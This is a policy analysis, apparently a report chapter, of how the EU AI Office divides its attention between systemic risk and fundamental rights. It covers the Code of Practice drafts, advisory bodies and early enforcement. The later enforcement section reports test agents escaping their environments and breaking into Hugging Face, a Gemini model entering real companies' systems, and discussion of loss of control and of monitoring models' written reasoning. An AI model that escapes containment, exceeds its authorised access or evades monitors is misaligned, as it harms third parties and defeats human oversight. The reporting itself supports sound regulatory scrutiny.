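The EDPS created an AI unit in October 2024. According to the EDPS's *Call for Expression of Interest for an Establishment of a Database*, the unit handles complaints, audits systems and reviews the fundamental-rights impact assessments that institutions submit. It also certifies certain biometric systems, including those meant to recognise emotions. The same small team therefore checks both how a system behaves and how it affects people's rights, which makes the EDPS a closer model for combining the two than anything in the Act's arrangements for private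 companies.

The EDPS's recruitment still closely resembled the AI Office's. The EDPS preferred lawyers with experience in market surveillance, product or consumer regulation, data protection or AI, and did not list equality law. It did tell applicants that work on borders and policing would require coordination with fundamental rights authorities, which the Commission did not tell its own legal officers. The EDPS had about 120 staff in total at the time. Its remit covers only a small share of the AI used in Europe, though that share includes sensitive uses such as border control by the EU agency Frontex.

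### Forum and panel compared

The Forum and the Scientific Panel have very different tools. Many Forum members represent an organisation, while Panel members sit in a personal capacity, as the European Commission (2025) specified when it invited applications.

| | Scientific Panel | Advisory Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 60 | 174, plus five permanent members |
| Pay | Fees for tasks that the AI Office requests; member states that use the panel may also have to pay | Article 67 provides none |
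| Confidential information | Members assigned to a task can see company material if the Office agrees to request it | No right of access |
| Power to trigger action | Can send a qualified alert, which the Office must process | Gives opinions on request |

A critic could read this as ranking experts on dangerous capabilities above those who speak for people harmed by biased software. The lack of pay is also harder on the Forum's smaller members, because a charity with five staff has to take someone off other work, while a multinational can assign an employee to the Forum as part of her job.

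The opposing view is that each body has the powers it needs for its job. Under Recital 150, which appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 67*, the Forum exists to involve stakeholders in applying the Act. Some of those stakeholders are companies, and it would be strange to let them read a rival's confidential test results or trigger an investigation of that rival. ENISA has the same kind of seat as FRA, so the legislators did not favour cybersecurity over rights. They also gave national rights bodies powers that no Forum member has, and those bodies can use what they learn in cases under equality or privacy law.

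The argument from legal tasks explains the Forum's weakness well, but not the gap at the level of models. An equality body can get documents and tests for a hiring tool, but under the AI Act it can't start a case about the general-purpose model underneath. It can only try to persuade a market surveillance authority to approach the Commission. FRA can't send an alert either, and the panel, which can, has only about seven members from ethics and law. Legislators could have let FRA send alerts without showing any company's secrets to the Forum.

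The legislators created that gap, but the Commission chose the Forum's members and start date, and it decides which questions to put to the Forum. The Commission is free to request an opinion on discrimination by general-purpose models, and FRA could help write it.

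## How the rules were drafted: the Code of Practice and the guidelines

The Commission asked a wide range of people about discrimination by general-purpose models when it organised the drafting of the Code of Practice, long before it appointed the Advisory Forum. The Code is voluntary and sets out how providers of such models can comply with the AI Act. The first two drafts required every provider of a model with systemic risk to treat large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. The drafters dropped that requirement in March 2025. The final text of July 2025 requires providers to consider risks to fundamental rights but allows them to conclude that their model poses none that count as systemic.

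### Who wrote the Code

The AI Office organised the drafting but left the writing to 13 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed in September 2024. Kroet reported that they led four working groups and that about 1,000 participants could comment in plenary sessions and workshops. The European Audiovisual Observatory dates the opening session to 30 September 2024.

The table describes each expert by their best-known work, though most have worked on other subjects too.

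| Working group | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver (computer science), Alexander Peukert (copyright law) | Rishi Bommasani (transparency of AI companies), Céline Castets-Renard (technology law) |
| 2. Risk assessment | Matthias Samwald (AI in medicine, AI safety) | Marta Ziosi (AI governance, algorithmic bias), Alexander Zacherl (evaluation of AI systems) |
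| 3. Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio (machine learning, AI safety) | Daniel Privitera (AI safety policy), Nitarshan Rajkumar (machine learning, government AI policy) |
| 4. Governance of risk | Marietje Schaake (technology policy, former MEP) | Anka Reuel (computer science, AI governance), Markus Anderljung (AI governance) |

Groups 2 to 4 wrote the rules on systemic risk. Both law professors, Peukert and Castets-Renard, were in group 1, which covered documentation and copyright. No equality lawyer worked on systemic risk, but some of the nine people who did had experience with rights. Ziosi had co-written a study of bias in a predictive policing tool, and Schaake had worked on digital rights in the European Parliament. In a statement that opens the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the nine described themselves as independent experts with experience in industry,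 academia and policymaking. Samwald, Bengio, Anderljung and Castets-Renard later joined the Scientific Panel.

The Office selected the experts, gave them organisational support and legal advice, and then had to judge, with the AI Board, whether the Code was adequate. The Code is therefore partly the Office's work, but outsiders cannot tell whether an official or a chair wrote a given sentence.

The Commission received 427 submissions before the drafting began, 354 survey responses on the first draft and 336 on the second. The chairs also held separate workshops for the companies that make general-purpose models. Civil society groups could attend the working groups from the start, but when the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) came out in March, the chairs were still planning extra workshops for them, and discrimination was no longer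 on the mandatory list.

### Discrimination in each draft

The drafters renamed the list of mandatory risks in every version.

| Version | Heading of the mandatory list | Heading of the other list | Place of discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 November 2024 | "Types of systemic risks" | None, only a paragraph on further risks | Mandatory |
| 19 December 2024 | "Selected Systemic Risks" | "Additional risks for consideration" | Mandatory |
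| 11 March 2025 | "Selected types of systemic risk" | "Other types of risks for potential consideration in the selection of systemic risks" | Other list |
| 10 July 2025 | "Specified systemic risks" | "Types of risks" | Other list, which providers must work through |

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed six risks that signatories, the providers who sign the Code, "will treat" as systemic: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, the automated use of models for AI research, manipulation, and "large-scale discrimination", meaning illegal discrimination against individuals, communities or societies. Privacy had a weaker place, because signatories "may identify" large-scale surveillance as a further risk but do not have to. The draft left open how to deal with AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images,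 and the chairs asked participants for their views.

The December text, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), treats discrimination in more detail than any other version. The chairs gave two examples. In one, organisations widely use a model to make important decisions about people. In the other, developers build applications on a model and pass its discriminatory patterns on to many products, as would happen with the thousand ranking tools. The chairs also narrowed the category to exclude lawful free expression, art, and the deliberate misuse of a model to discriminate.

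The December text would have required a provider to set risk tiers, or graded levels of danger, for each systemic risk it identified. At least one tier had to mark the point at which the risk became unacceptable, and the provider had to justify where it drew that line. For the chatbot that marks down CVs with Turkish or Nigerian names, the provider might have written that it would not release a model if its scores for CVs that differed only in the name varied by more than a certain amount. No major company had published such a limit for discrimination.

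The December draft also had a middle category, which covered privacy infringements, surveillance, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. Signatories committed to considering these when they looked for additional systemic risks, so they could no longer ignore them.

In an information box above the lists, the AI Office pointed out that systemic risk is a basic concept of the Act and needs one meaning for all providers, including those who don't sign the Code. It wrote that the lists of risks "might ultimately be better placed" in its own guidelines. This is one of the few places in the record where the Office speaks about the risk lists in its own name. Its comment is about legal form, and the Office did not hint that it wanted discrimination removed. But when the Commission described its planned guidance in March, it named topics such as who counts as a provider and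 how the rules apply to open-source models, and did not mention a list of risks.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) cut the mandatory list to four risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Discrimination moved to an appendix of other risks. Tech Policy Press' *Human rights are universal, not optional* quotes the entries on fundamental rights, which include freedom of expression, non-discrimination and privacy.

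A provider now had to assess a risk from that appendix only if it was reasonably foreseeable that the model would pose the risk and the risk was "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model. Even then, the provider did not have to set risk tiers. So from 11 March 2025 a company could acknowledge that its model was biased, argue that smaller models were biased as well, and not assess the risk any further.

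The rules on incidents gave rights a firmer place. Signatories had to report an infringement of EU law protecting fundamental rights within 15 days of learning that their model was involved, compared with two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity incident. The duty helps only after somebody has discovered the infringement and traced it to the model.

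### The chairs' reasons

In the draft, the chairs explained the change by saying that the risks on the second list were serious but "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", according to CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). CDT is the Center for Democracy & Technology, the digital rights organisation where Lazaro Cabrera works. The other laws were the GDPR, the EU's data protection law; the Digital Services Act, for online platforms; and the Digital Markets Act, for the largest digital companies.

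The chairs also gave practical reasons. Participants had told them that risk tiers did not suit every risk, and the chairs said they wanted a process for identifying risks that was "practical and feasible". They didn't identify the participants.

A third reason, probably the most important, is visible in the wording. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to high-impact capabilities. In December the chairs had traced discrimination to a model's "propensities", or tendencies, which fits that definition badly. By March they were applying the definition strictly to every risk outside the mandatory four.

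The strict reading isn't applied quite evenly, since loss of control also depends on tendencies. A very capable model poses that danger only if it is inclined to evade its overseers. The chairs could answer that loss of control still requires great capability, while discrimination does not. Sabotaging a laboratory takes ability as well as inclination, but a small model from years ago can rate someone lower for having a foreign name.

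The effect of industry pressure is harder to judge. The chairs needed companies to sign a voluntary text, and a mandatory duty with a disputed legal basis would have given companies a reason to refuse. An opinion piece in Tech Policy Press also describes a meeting where one participant, who was not named under the Chatham House Rule, spoke of reducing requirements on AI companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. This is consistent with the Office's duty to promote AI, but it is one person's remark, and that person may not have worked for the Commission or on the Code.

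### Objections from rights organisations and legislators

Rights organisations criticised the March draft within days, and CDT made the most thorough case. It first argued that the drafters had added an extra test. Under the Act, a provider owes systemic-risk duties only if its model crosses a threshold, but the draft also required each risk to be tied separately to the capabilities that put the model over that threshold. CDT argued that the scale of a model's impact should count as well, because the Act's recitals describe systemic risk as growing with both capability and reach. A bias that matters little in a rarely used model harms many people once thousands of firms build on that model.

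CDT also argued that bias sometimes comes from capability. It cited research on dialect prejudice which found that larger language models understood African-American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. If such bias grows with scale, a provider can't dismiss it as a flaw that all models share equally. The finding counters the blanket claim that discrimination has nothing to do with capability, but it covers only one dialect of American English and models that are now old. A European provider would want to see the result for, say, Turkish-accented German. Showing that bias grows with scale also falls short of showing that it is specific to more capable models.

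The longest part of CDT's paper concerns the other laws, and here the chairs' position looks weakest:

- Most of the Act's rights rules apply to finished AI systems. A system can be built on a model with systemic risk and still fall outside the high-risk list, and then those rules don't apply.
- The maker of a high-risk system must manage risks to rights only where it can reduce them through the system's design or through technical information. CDT reads this as excluding a bias that lies in the underlying model.
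- Under the draft Code, model providers had to document how they detect biases in their data but did not have to share this with the companies that build on the model.
- The GDPR applies to AI models case by case, depending partly on whether personal data can be extracted from the model.
- The Digital Services Act requires assessments of risks to rights only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act contains no duty to assess risks to rights at all.

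The second point is debatable, since a firm that builds a hiring tool could test and correct the model's scores, or pick a different model. But CDT's overall argument is stronger now than when CDT wrote it, because the drafters left discrimination to a part of the Act that the Digital Omnibus then postponed by 16 months.

CDT also pointed out two inconsistencies. Under Article 41, the Commission can write its own rules if technical standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights, so it would be odd to accept the same failing in a code. The Act also requires the Code to take account of international approaches, and the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* lists privacy among the systemic risks of general-purpose AI. Bengio chaired that report while chairing working group 3.

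In April, civil society participants in the drafting protested in the *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025), published by the 5Rights Foundation, a children's online rights group. The signatories feared that model providers would refuse to give other companies information about risks the providers had not selected. They also thought the Code would be a poor starting point for later technical standards, because it would mention fundamental rights only for information. The copy published by CDT (2025) adds that external assessors would examine only the risks the provider had identified. An assessor hired to test a chatbot for cyberattack skills would have no reason to run the CV test.

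Others had narrower concerns. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which had sat in three of the four working groups, complained that the draft downgraded rights to "optional". WITNESS (2025), which helps people use video to document abuses, worried about the public's ability to detect AI-generated content. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compared general-purpose models to car engines, for which regulators set safety standards rather than leaving every fault to be found in each car built around them.

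Members of the European Parliament objected too. The joint letter cites an MLex report of 25 March 2025 whose headline mentioned EU legislators' "great concern" about the Code. The members objected mainly on constitutional grounds, because Parliament had voted for a definition of systemic risk that includes fundamental rights and a group of appointed experts was now narrowing it in a voluntary document.

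### Objections from companies

Companies mostly complained that the drafts demanded too much. Large American technology firms called them restrictive and a burden on innovation, Kroet reported, while publishers had a separate dispute with the drafters over copyright.

Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing open AI models, objected in its *EU AI Act* comments to the four risks that remained, having opposed the list since the first draft. It argued that requiring every developer to assess such risks would shut smaller companies and researchers out of developing these models. It welcomed regular updates to the Code partly because companies could then concentrate on "more immediate concerns" instead of predicting the technology years ahead. On that point Hugging Face was closer to the rights organisations than to the chairs, although it wanted fewer compulsory assessments and the rights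 organisations wanted at least one more.

The Commission could not satisfy both sets of objections. It missed its deadline of 2 May 2025, which an official told Kroet was because it had received requests to extend the consultations.

### What the final chapter requires

The final Code appeared on 10 July 2025. In its Safety and Security chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, kept the four risks from March, and every signatory with a systemic-risk model has to assess them:

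- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, chiefly a model that makes it easier to develop or use such weapons.
- Loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence, where a model enables large-scale or sophisticated attacks.
- Harmful manipulation, where a model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large groups or important decision-makers.

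The definition of harmful manipulation mentions fundamental rights and exploiting people based on protected characteristics, such as ethnicity or religion. A campaign that used a chatbot to frighten a minority away from voting could fall under it. The biased hiring tool would not, because it isn't used to persuade the applicant.

Discrimination of the ordinary kind comes in through a separate search for further systemic risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by a Dutch organisation that contributed to the drafting, covers this step in its account of the chapter. It works roughly as follows:

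1. The provider lists the risks that could stem from its model and be systemic. It starts from five broad types, which are risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must take into account what is known about similar models and past incidents, and anything relevant that the AI Office or the Scientific Panel has communicated.
2. It analyses each risk on the list, including whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread through the value chain.
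3. It decides on that basis which of them are systemic risks of this model.

A risk that survives the third step gets almost the same treatment as a specified one.

| Stage | The four specified risks | Discrimination and other harm to rights |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Always included | Included only if the provider concludes that the risk is systemic |
| Scenarios of how the harm could occur | Required | Required once included |
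| Model evaluations and other analysis | Required | Required once included |
| Deciding what is acceptable | The provider must define risk tiers | The provider may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable |
| Report to the AI Office | Results of the assessment | How the provider carried out the search, and results for any risk included |

This is better for rights than the March draft. A provider can't skip the subject by saying that no such risk was foreseeable, because it has to draw up the list in every case. But whether a risk is systemic still depends on high-impact capabilities, and the provider decides that first. The company behind the biased chatbot would have to list discrimination and consider it. It could then write that older models mark down the same names, conclude that the risk isn't systemic, and run no CV tests.

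The last row of the table matters most for the Office. Samwald and colleagues require the provider to describe its search in the model report, so officials can see the argument and reject it. The Scientific Panel can also have some influence on the search without issuing a formal alert. If the panel published evidence that bias in a widely used model gets worse with scale, every signatory would have to address that evidence in its next search. Outsiders will find the search harder to check, because signatories have to publish summaries of their reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

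The Code allows the Office to treat discrimination as a systemic risk but doesn't make that the default. Every report will cover cyber offence whether or not anyone at the Office asks about it, but discrimination will get serious attention only if someone there is interested and knows enough to argue with a company's lawyers.

### Who signed

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral AI signed the Code. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The Commission and the AI Board approved the Code as adequate on 1 August 2025, the day before model providers' duties took effect.

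Although Meta did not sign the Code, it still has to assess systemic risks under Article 55, and the legal definition of those risks still includes fundamental rights. It has to show compliance in some other way and will probably face more questions from the Office. Even for signatories, the drafters stated in each version that following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance, so the Office could in principle tell a signatory that it had wrongly left discrimination out of its risk assessment.

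The Office can also encourage changes to the Code when new systemic risks emerge. Discrimination could be restored to the mandatory list, but companies would have to agree to the new version, and any that disliked it could keep to the old one or leave the Code.

### The guidelines on bans and high-risk uses

The Commission dealt with most rights questions in separate documents. It published guidelines on the Act's prohibited practices on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans took effect and five weeks before the drafters took discrimination off the mandatory list. The guidelines explain each ban with examples of what is and isn't allowed. For instance, the ban on inferring emotions at work also protects job applicants, so an employer can't use software that claims to read a candidate's enthusiasm from her face. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle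 what the Act means.

These guidelines do apply to companies that make general-purpose models, through their products. The Commission expects the provider of a general chatbot to build in safeguards against foreseeable uses that the Act prohibits. The Code requires similar safeguards for weapons and hacking, and the same engineers would probably build both. But the Commission published the guidelines before the Code was final, so it could not rely on the Code's methods for testing safeguards.

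Article 6 required the Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026 explaining, with practical examples, which uses count as high-risk. The Commission consulted the public in the summer of 2025 but missed the deadline. The guidelines matter a good deal for discrimination because some AI systems on the Act's list escape the high-risk rules if they perform only a narrow or preparatory task. A firm that sells software for sorting CVs, for example, needs to know whether sorting is preparatory. It probably isn't if the software profiles applicants, because the Act always treats profiling as high-risk in the listed uses.

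### The impact-assessment questionnaire

The most specific document on rights is the template questionnaire for the fundamental-rights impact assessments that some deployers must carry out. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, the Office is to develop the template, "including through an automated tool", to simplify compliance for deployers. By early November 2026 the European Commission was collecting feedback on a draft.

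Without the Omnibus, this would have been too late, because deployers' first assessments would have been due from August. The Office now has about a year to finish. The Code was late too, by ten weeks, but model providers had it before their duties began.

National human rights institutions had asked for a consultation more than a year earlier. Their European network, ENNHRI (2025), recommended that the Commission involve the public in developing the questionnaire and write separate guidance on how to do an assessment. It also wanted assessors to have expertise in fundamental rights, or help from someone who does, and wanted the assessments to serve mainly to prevent violations. A simplified questionnaire with an automated tool could easily undermine prevention if a council employee can tick through it in an afternoon. But many councils have nobody who could do a fuller assessment, and a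 short form completed honestly may protect more applicants than a long one copied from a consultant.

### Which unit led, and do the documents connect?

The Commission publishes these documents in its own name or the Office's, usually without crediting a unit. Judging by the units' remits, A.3 would have handled the Code's chapter on systemic risk, and A.2 the guidelines on bans and high-risk systems and the questionnaire. But A.3 was still hiring and had no permanent head for most of the Code's drafting, so officials from A.2 may have done more of the work than the organisation chart would lead one to expect. Sioli was responsible for both units throughout.

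The two sets of documents are only loosely connected. In the March draft, signatories accepted that the Code is to be read together with any AI Office guidance on the Act. This would include the guidelines on bans, but the chairs did not name any guidance. By remarking that other parts of the Act deal better with discrimination, the chairs left the problem to those parts, but they did not arrange for findings made there to inform how providers apply the Code. For example, they could have required a provider to reconsider its list of risks when national authorities find the same bias in several products.

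The March draft's transparency section does create one practical link, since it lets the Office ask a model's provider for documentation on behalf of a national authority checking a high-risk system built on the model. But the authority has to know that it needs the documents, and they may contain little about bias if the provider decided early on that bias was not a systemic risk.

The questionnaire is still a draft, so the Office could also easily use it to have deployers name the general-purpose model underneath their system and report any signs of discrimination they find. If forty councils reported the same problem with tools built on one model, A.2 could pass this to A.3 as evidence that the risk spreads through the value chain. Article 27 requires deployers to send their results to the market surveillance authorities, so the Office would need those authorities to share them.

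## What the Office has enforced so far

The AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and in the first four months it mainly used them to ask companies questions. Those made public concerned security, copyright and models that had escaped their test environments. By early December, the press had reported no model evaluation, no designation of a model as having systemic risk, no corrective order and no fine. The Commission also acted on a major rights scandal over sexualised images that people made with the chatbot Grok, but it used a different law and team.

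### The August requests for information

The AI Office made its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, so he saw the process from the companies' side. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, which is probably a mistake because the press was reporting on the requests by the 26th.

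Commissioner Virkkunen described the safety questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Office asked companies how they stop people, or AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but she said some providers had received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months.

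A much larger set of requests, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the recipients were in the US, Europe and Asia. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

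These requests, titled "Simple request for information", are not fully binding. Companies have a legal duty to answer, but the Commission can fine a company for not answering only after it has sent a second request, according to Euractiv. Mondaq notes that each request must include a warning about fines for wrong or misleading answers, so these are riskier than not answering.

None of the reported questions mentions discrimination or privacy. The Office could still learn about both from the answers, because a company that monitors its chatbot after release might notice biased scoring as well as hacking. Copyright is also a fundamental right in a sense, since the EU Charter protects intellectual property. But enforcing it mostly benefits authors and publishers, and we can infer little from that about how the Office would treat a rejected job applicant.

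### Escaped agents

The Office's powers took effect only weeks after agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. An agent is a model that carries out a multi-step task on its own, using tools such as a web browser. Other companies had similar incidents. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google disclosed in September that one of its Gemini models had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. The model had guessed login details that it took to be part of the exercise.

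A Commission spokesman responded that it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September. The Commission was also building secure test environments to examine models itself, and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this.

On 6 November the Office sent both companies further questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen announced them to journalists in Lisbon. She wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were responsible. She said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. In her view, the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

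Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* had already described the matter as an investigation, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) used similar language in October. In Lisbon, Virkkunen was more cautious, saying that the Office was still analysing the first answers and that an investigation was a possible next step. So "investigation" in the October coverage probably meant the requests themselves.

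The Office may also face an argument about whether the Act applies. Some lawyers think it covers only models on the market, which would exclude a model still being tested. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Punto Informatico expects this reading to lead to legal disputes. A company could argue that a break-in does not put a product on the market. The Commission's reading seems sensible as policy, because an escaped model can do as much damage as a released one, but no court has tested it.

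### Anthropic and Mythos

The Office began dealing with Anthropic over its model Claude Mythos before the Office could compel anyone. By June 2026 Anthropic had offered ENISA access, according to Pisonero Hernández. Virkkunen's reported reply to Parliament leaves open whether the Office's own evaluators could test the model.

The offer was voluntary, but Anthropic will have less freedom to choose who tests its next model now that the Office can require access. The Commission also treated the problem as part of wider cybersecurity policy. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Virkkunen said that advanced AI can produce working attacks in minutes or hours, while a major vulnerability can cost more than €1 million on the grey market. She said the Commission had responded by talking to member states, AI providers, industry and international partners.

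None of this had much to do with fundamental rights, which is unsurprising because people were worried about Mythos's ability to find security flaws in software.

### The panel's special meeting

On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting. The European Commission lists three subjects, all of them central to AI safety research:

- Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system.
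- Monitorability is how well people can tell what a model is doing or planning, for example by reading the reasoning it writes out before it acts.
- Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems design and train their successors, with less and less human involvement.

The escaped agents connect the first two. A monitor could have stopped them if their written reasoning had clearly shown a plan to leave the test environment. If models stop writing readable reasoning, monitors lose that chance.

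At the meeting Virkkunen listed incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations, Punto Informatico reported. Two panel members, vice-chair Nicolas Moës and Adam Gleave, had spoken about them at a conference in New York two weeks earlier. They thought the world had avoided a catastrophe either by chance or because the models were pursuing very narrow objectives, according to El Cronista's *UN*. Independent researchers, not the companies, had discovered breaches in Australia's public healthcare system.

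The meeting shows that the Office and the panel can react to events within weeks. It is limited evidence about priorities, because no comparable rights scandal has come up since the panel was formed. The Grok scandal broke months before the Commission appointed the panel's members.

### Grok and the Digital Services Act

Shortly before Christmas 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, gained a button for editing images on his social network X, according to Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*. Users asked it to undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

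The Commission investigated X under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The DSA also requires the largest platforms to assess "systemic risks", but these are risks from the platform's service, including harm to rights and to children, regardless of any model's capabilities. The AI Office and the staff who enforce the DSA are both part of DG CONNECT, but they work in different directorates.

According to Vergnolle, X had made the Commission's case fairly easy. X had published three annual risk reports, and none mentioned Grok. In one, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread as a low risk. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it. As of 3 December 2026, the Commission had not decided the case. Vergnolle also reports intense pressure from the US administration to enforce the DSA less.

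The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, but for earlier infringements. It accepted X's proposed remedies in July 2026, according to Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026). Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened its own Grok investigation in January and is now deciding whether X broke the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*. X told Ofcom about new restrictions on Grok.

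The Commission had good reason to use the Digital Services Act (DSA). When the AI-made intimate images spread, the AI Office had no enforcement powers over models, and the AI Act did not explicitly ban tools for making such images. The scandal persuaded governments and Parliament to add a ban.

Since the Digital Omnibus took effect in July, though, the Office should be Grok's only supervisor under the AI Act, because Musk's companies make both the model and the chatbot and because Grok is part of a very large platform. xAI signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter, so the Office could ask whether xAI's search for systemic risks had covered this one. The Office may already have asked, since the Commission hasn't published the names of everyone who got the August questions.

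### The new ban and the routes for complaints

The ban took effect on 2 December, and the Commission sent more requests under the DSA the same day. It asked Google Play, Google Search, Apple's App Store and Meta how they keep "nudification" apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). It also asked whether they had assessed the risk of fuelling violence against women, and how they stop minors from downloading the apps. Questioning app stores makes sense when the makers of such apps are small and easily replaced.

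National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement of the ban, and which of them takes a case depends on who made the app. If a two-person firm builds an undressing app on a large developer's image model, a national authority supervises the firm and the AI Office supervises the developer. The authority can ask the Office for information about the model, and the Office could then check whether the developer's safeguards were too weak. This is probably the most likely kind of joint case before the high-risk rules begin.

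The Commission has also published draft guidelines on the ban, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027. People can go straight to court or complain to the authorities, and the Office has a complaint tool for the AI systems it supervises. Mätzler mentions a separate tool for whistleblowers and a reporting channel for companies that build on models.

A discrimination complaint could arrive through these channels, but if it concerned a developer's own hiring software, officials would have little to enforce before December 2027. Privacy complaints can also go to a national data protection authority, which can act under the GDPR without involving the AI Office. Outsiders rarely learn of either kind of complaint unless the complainant goes public. It would help if the Office published yearly totals by subject, even without naming companies.

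### The two lists side by side

The table includes the panel meeting because it contributed to the Office's supervision, although it was not an enforcement step. Copyright has its own label because it fits neither mandate well.

| Date | Action | Concern | Law | Who acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 August 2026 | Questions on security, outside testing and monitoring | Systemic risk | AI Act | AI Office |
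| 24 August 2026 | Questions to more than 30 companies on training data | Copyright | AI Act | AI Office |
| 9 October 2026 | Special meeting on loss of control | Systemic risk | AI Act | Scientific Panel |
| 6 November 2026 | Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents | Systemic risk | AI Act | AI Office |
| Undecided in December 2026 | Investigation of X over Grok images | Rights | DSA | DG CONNECT's platform staff |
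| 2 December 2026 | Questions to Google, Apple and Meta about nudification apps | Rights | DSA | DG CONNECT's platform staff |
| From 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI-made intimate images, with draft guidelines | Rights | AI Act | AI Office and national authorities |

The Commission's actions are split fairly evenly between systemic risk and fundamental rights, and its Grok investigation has gone further than anything under the AI Act. The AI Office's own actions heavily favour systemic risk. So far, the two mandates have been handled separately in practice, mostly under two different laws.

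Four months of largely confidential supervision is weak evidence for any firmer conclusion. Virkkunen said officials had talked closely with some providers instead of sending them requests, so the published actions leave out an unknown share of the Office's work. Those conversations could have covered bias at length.

The DSA's history also suggests that four months is too early to expect much. The Commission has supervised the largest platforms since April 2023 and has opened more than a dozen proceedings. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* counts 20 preliminary findings of infringement but only three companies fined: Temu, AliExpress and X. By that standard, the lack of AI Act fines is almost no evidence of which risks the Office takes seriously.

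### Why the Office's list leans towards systemic risk

The legal timetable explains the lack of cases about hiring or credit tools, but not what the Office asked in August. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes what began on 2 August, and Mätzler notes that this included enforcement of the Act's existing bans, several of which protect rights. Article 55 became enforceable the same day for every kind of systemic risk. With little extra work, the Office could also have asked each company how it had assessed discrimination, but nobody has reported that it did.

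The summer's incidents explain more than what the staff had studied. Virkkunen said that the risks were currently concentrated in cybersecurity, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, and the November questions were a direct response to the escapes. The Office would have looked negligent if it had ignored 700 agents attacking a company.

Incidents have driven action on rights too. The Grok images led to an investigation and a new ban within a year. Both scandals were sudden and visible, and the victims or targets knew what had happened to them. When a ranking tool marks down foreign names, the harm is gradual and hidden, and the people affected don't know about it. If the Office acts mainly in response to incidents, it will tend to overlook harms of this kind, including most discrimination, even if it fully intends to protect rights.

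Staff expertise is harder to test as an explanation. The AI Safety unit's officials have mostly technical backgrounds, so they would naturally ask about stolen models and escaped agents, but officials with any background would have asked about those things this autumn. To separate the effect of expertise from that of outside pressure, one would need to see what the Office does when the pressure eases. If it equips the test environments to run paired CVs through a model as well as to count successful hacks, that would be evidence that someone there sees bias as something to measure.

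The last explanation is that other bodies already enforce rights. This explains the Grok case well, because the DSA team had the powers and the experience, but it works less well for general-purpose models, where no other authority can enforce Article 55. It has also become weaker for Grok, because since 2 December the Office has been able to use the new ban against the chatbot directly. A case under the ban would need evaluators who can get round the chatbot's refusals and lawyers who can judge whether the safeguards were reasonable for the people in the pictures.

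## What studies of regulators with several goals suggest

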